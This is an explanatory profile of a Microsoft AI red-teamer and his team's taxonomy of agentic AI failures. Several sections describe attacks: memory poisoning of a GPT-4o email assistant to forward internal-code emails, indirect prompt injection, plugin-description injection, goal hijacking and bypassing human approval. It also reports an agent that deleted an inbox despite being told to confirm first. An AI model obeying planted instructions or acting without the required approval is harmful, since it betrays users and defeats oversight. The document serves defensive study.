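When a host asked Minnich and Bryan what kept them awake at night, Minnich worried that companies were giving language models more data and more ability to act for users, and that they were putting models into fields such as medicine too early. Bryan shared the second worry and said his biggest concern was "irresponsible usage of this technology". He said AI had powerful uses, but in plenty of cases people should use it very carefully or not at all. He did not think it was inherently less secure or less safe than many other technologies. On this view, the danger depends mostly on where people use AI, a point his team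 later made the first of its published lessons.

One of the hosts had raised a difficulty with the claim about security a few minutes earlier. An old rule of secure design is to keep the commands that control a system apart from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as text. The taxonomy that Bryan led the following year describes AI agents as unable to tell the two apart. Databases once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing commands into web forms. Programmers now have a dependable way to prevent that, but nobody has an equally dependable fix for language models. Bryan's claim is therefore too optimistic about any AI system that reads text from strangers, though it may hold for one that sees only its owner's documents.

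On a podcast hosted by other Microsoft employees, Bryan also praised the company's principles for using generative AI and worried that other organisations might lack them. His praise is weak evidence about Microsoft, given that he and the hosts worked there. His worry is easier to accept, because a small firm can rent a powerful model without having anyone to test it.

Bryan said that nobody can fully separate security from responsible AI, though people talk about them as two sides of red teaming. A security flaw can lead to harmful output, and potentially the reverse. For example, an intruder who can rewrite a chatbot's instructions could make it insult customers.

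This was one reason he wanted testers of varied backgrounds. Besides people from security and data science, he looked for people from different cultures who spoke different languages and could spot bias that others would miss. He thought anyone who wanted to take part should do so. Colleagues from elsewhere in Microsoft had joined some operations and thought of harms that the red team had not considered.

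Bryan was wary of treating models like people. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, and it often looks like persuasion to a human reader. Bryan thought a jailbreak's success probably had more to do with the model's weights and how the model distributes attention across the text than with persuasion.

### A forecast about autonomy

One speaker in the episode also made a forecast that now looks wrong, saying they did not expect a move to much more autonomous AI "in the short term". The speaker said Microsoft's AI products still let a person review what the system decided or did.

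The published transcript has no speaker labels. The remark is probably Bryan's, since it contains "kind of" five times and he used the phrase constantly. This is weak evidence, and the speaker could have been Minnich or one of the hosts.

The forecast held for about a year. By early 2026, Microsoft wrote that more than 80% of leaders already used agents or planned to within the year, though it sells agents and has reason to stress their popularity. Human review has also proved less reliable than the speaker assumed. In February 2026, according to ICAEW, a British accountancy institute, an open-source agent called OpenClaw began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting. She had to switch off her computer to stop it. The agent had worked on a small practice inbox, but her real one was so large that the agent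 lost her original instruction.

### A taxonomy of how agents fail

Bryan's most substantial work on AI risk is a paper about AI agents, which the AI Red Team released on 24 April 2025. He is the first of its more than two dozen authors. Microsoft credits his colleague Giorgio Severi with leading the accompanying case study.

In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a system could go wrong and working out what would follow. They interviewed outside developers of agents and consulted other groups at Microsoft. They attacked existing agents to make them fail, and reviewed code and threat models, which are accounts of who might attack a system and how. They also read research on agents that nobody had yet built.

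Microsoft's first taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems gives no number of interviews or tests, so readers can't tell how many entries are based on observed failures. When Microsoft announced the taxonomy, it stressed "concrete and realistic failures". A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* called the first version "largely forward-looking", which is probably the fairer description.

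The result is a grid of 27 failure modes. Security failures damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Safety failures harm users or society, for instance by giving one group worse service. Bryan and colleagues call a failure novel if it occurs only in agents, and existing if other AI systems have it too but agents make it likelier or more harmful. These examples come from their scenarios:

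| | Novel | Existing |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Six failure modes. An attacker adds ten agents to a group that decides by vote, and all ten vote the same way. | Ten failure modes. A manager asks an agent for advice about a struggling employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. |
| Safety | Four failure modes. An agent that schedules meetings worldwide favours staff in the US, so others have to work at bad hours. | Seven failure modes. An agent asks permission to send an email without saying who will get it or what it contains, and the user agrees. |

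The grid seems to support Bryan's remark on the podcast that security and safety can't be fully separated. It puts an agent that dismisses an employee under security and one that empties a database to make room for new entries under safety, though neither case involves an attacker. The personnel agent's excess access could be a reason to classify its case as security, since limiting access is ordinary security work, but the database agent could also have done with less access.

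Some entries have little to do with hacking. In one scenario, a company hands its bookkeeping to an agent, the agent's supplier goes out of business, and no employee remembers how to produce the accounts. In another, a vulnerable person falls in love with an agent and grieves when an update resets its personality.

Bryan and colleagues also describe eight possible effects of these failures. One is misalignment, in which an agent pursues a purpose that neither its user nor its creator wants. They attribute this either to faults in data and models or to deliberate attacks. Another is action abuse, in which an agent keeps its original purpose but also pursues an attacker's.

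### Design advice

Most of the advice is for people still designing an agent. Each agent should have its own identity, so that its owner can limit what it may do and later trace its actions. Only the parts of a system that need the memory should be able to read or change it, and users should be able to correct what is stored there. Developers should confine an agent to the files, programs or rooms it needs, and keep logs that would reveal a failure quickly.

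Bryan and colleagues recommend fixed controls on the order of an agent's actions and on the tools it can use at each stage. Yue's accident illustrates the need for such controls, because her request for confirmation was only text that the agent had to retain. A check in the mail program's code would have worked even after the agent lost the instruction. Bryan and colleagues accept that these controls remove some of the freedom that makes agents useful, and they leave each developer to decide how to balance the two.

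They call indirect prompt injection "potentially the most significant failure mode" because agents constantly read outside material and a successful injection can cause many of the other failures. They advise trusting such material less and helping the model distinguish data from instructions, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

The taxonomy leaves out faults that agents inherit from their underlying models. It also does not rank the 27 failures by likelihood, so a company may not know which to address first.

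### The poisoned email assistant

The case study tests memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory and the agent follows it later. Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It could answer an email, ignore it or notify its owner, and it decided for itself what to remember.

The assistant first received an email with a hidden instruction to forward certain messages to an outsider. It then received 30 test emails. Ten needed an answer, and all ten concerned the company's internal code, the subject the attacker wanted to spy on. The assistant forwarded four of the ten.

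In the six failed attempts, the assistant had answered without searching its memory. The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions to make it search its memory before every reply, a sensible instruction for an assistant that needs to know the background to a question. The attack's success rate rose to more than 80%.

A more diligent assistant was easier to exploit because the planted instruction could do nothing until the assistant read it. The attack needs two things to happen:

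chance of success = chance that the assistant checks its memory × chance that it then obeys

In the first test, the assistant checked its memory four times out of ten and obeyed what it found each time, so the result was 40%. In the second, it checked every time, so the result depended only on how often it obeyed. The second version did not make it more likely to obey. The flaw in both was that the assistant trusted whatever it found in its memory.

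Ten emails are too few to measure a rate, because four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If the team sent the same ten emails once each in the second test, "more than 80%" means nine or ten successes. The explanation is better supported than the percentages, because the team could see that the assistant had not opened its memory in any of the failed cases.

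The test used a single model, a purpose-built assistant and emails on one subject. It shows that such an attack can work, but not how often it would work against a commercial product, especially now that GPT-4o is an old model. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so most of its work would look normal and a victim might not notice the attack.

Bryan and colleagues suggest two defences. Someone or something outside the assistant should approve each new memory, and the system should check that a stored memory is relevant and accurate before acting on it. A person would find it tiresome to approve dozens of memories a day.

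Memory poisoning has since been used outside research. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one could make a user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were advertising rather than stealing, but their method also relied on the assistant treating its stored memories as reliable. In June, Microsoft (2026) added that memory lets an attacker spread an attack over time, which makes it harder to investigate.

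### Which risks he thought likeliest

The taxonomy did not rank the problems, but two weeks after it came out, Bryan told Lemos that four were more immediate: agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and human-in-the-loop bypass. In agent compromise, an attacker replaces an agent's instructions or the model behind it. Human-in-the-loop bypass means getting around a step where a person should approve an action.

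Only agent compromise is in the novel column of Bryan's grid, although the headline of Lemos's article described agents as failing in "novel ways". The other three failures had already affected other AI systems. Bryan seems to have worried more about known weaknesses in systems that can now send emails and move files than about unusual failures among groups of agents.

Bryan said that memory poisoning could "significantly increase overall attack success rates", was hard to detect and fairly simple to carry out. The case study supports the last two points better than the first. It did not compare poisoning with an attack that did not use memory, and the success rate rose because the team changed the assistant's instructions.

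He advised companies to identify early which threats apply to their own agents, because the design is the most effective place to deal with them. He also recommended setting trust boundaries between an agent's components, where one component checks what it receives from another, and treating a model's output with as much suspicion as text typed by a stranger. For example, if a model writes a command to delete customer records, a well-designed system would check whether the user may delete them before running the command.

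He also wanted companies to combine automated tests with manual red teaming before launch, then keep testing and monitoring the agent for as long as it was in use.

### The 2026 revision

Microsoft published a second version of the taxonomy in June 2026, after a year of testing agents already in use. The announcement lists no authors, so Bryan's part in the revision is unconfirmed. He was probably involved, since he was the team's technical lead that month.

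The update was partly a response to how fast agents had spread. OpenClaw had come out in January, and within 48 hours people had used it to create more than 2,100 agents. An early security audit found 512 vulnerabilities, and 336 of the available plugins were malicious. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen had also moved from research into everyday products, and the first version had no category for attacks on them.

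The revision adds seven categories. In one, an agent reads hostile instructions in an image or on a screen where a person would see nothing wrong. In another, it installs a plugin whose written description contains such instructions, which lets an attacker corrupt the agent without malicious code. A related category covers abuse of the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools.

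One agent may also claim permissions it does not have, and another may accept the claim. Planted information can bias a long session even though no single step looks suspicious. In goal hijacking, the agent appears to be doing its job but is working towards the attacker's aim. The last category concerns agents that reveal how they are built. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the testers could often get just by asking.

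Microsoft says the year's tests confirmed some of the original predictions and falsified others. It does not name the ones that failed, so outsiders can't judge how good the first version was, but they can roughly check Bryan's four priorities. Testers defeated human approval steps more consistently than any other safeguard. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also very common, often in combination. These are three of his four priorities, and goal hijacking is a refinement of the fourth.

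This is a good result for Bryan, but his own team produced the evidence. Red teamers choose what to attack, and people who expect an attack to work are likely to try it often. Tests by an outside group would be more convincing.

The new advice applies the original principles more strictly. Developers should verify every plugin before installing it, and agents should prove their identity cryptographically instead of just stating it. Microsoft warns that these protections are hard to add later, much as Bryan had told Lemos.

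### Frontier models and the future of red teaming

In March 2026, between the two versions, Bryan and Westerhoff spoke at the RSA Conference about testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the magazine story that Briefly excerpted that month, Westerhoff said the team might receive anything from a single product feature to a frontier model.

Bryan argued in 2024 that harm depends on how people use AI. If so, a frontier model is hard to test, because its developer can't foresee every product that will contain it. The revised taxonomy also includes some agent failures that testing a model by itself will not reveal, such as one agent's misplaced trust in another. A good test result for a model is therefore weak evidence that a payroll agent somebody later builds on it will be safe.

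In his latest known statements, from June 2026, Bryan told CSO that agents combine all the risks of ordinary software with all those of AI. He still wanted a wide range of testers, including people who think about psychological harm and the spread of misinformation. He described AI safety as a community effort in which "everyone has their role and responsibility". Two years earlier, he had worried that other organisations would use AI carelessly. In 2026 he pointed to Microsoft's free testing tools as a way for them to check their own systems.

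He expected the term "AI red teaming" to become almost redundant one day and the work to be simply red teaming, reasoning that people in every field would be using AI to do their jobs. Testing AI could remain a specialty even if all testers use AI. A conventional red team with excellent AI tools could break into a company's servers faster, but it would still need someone who could recognise when a chatbot was making a lonely user dependent on it.
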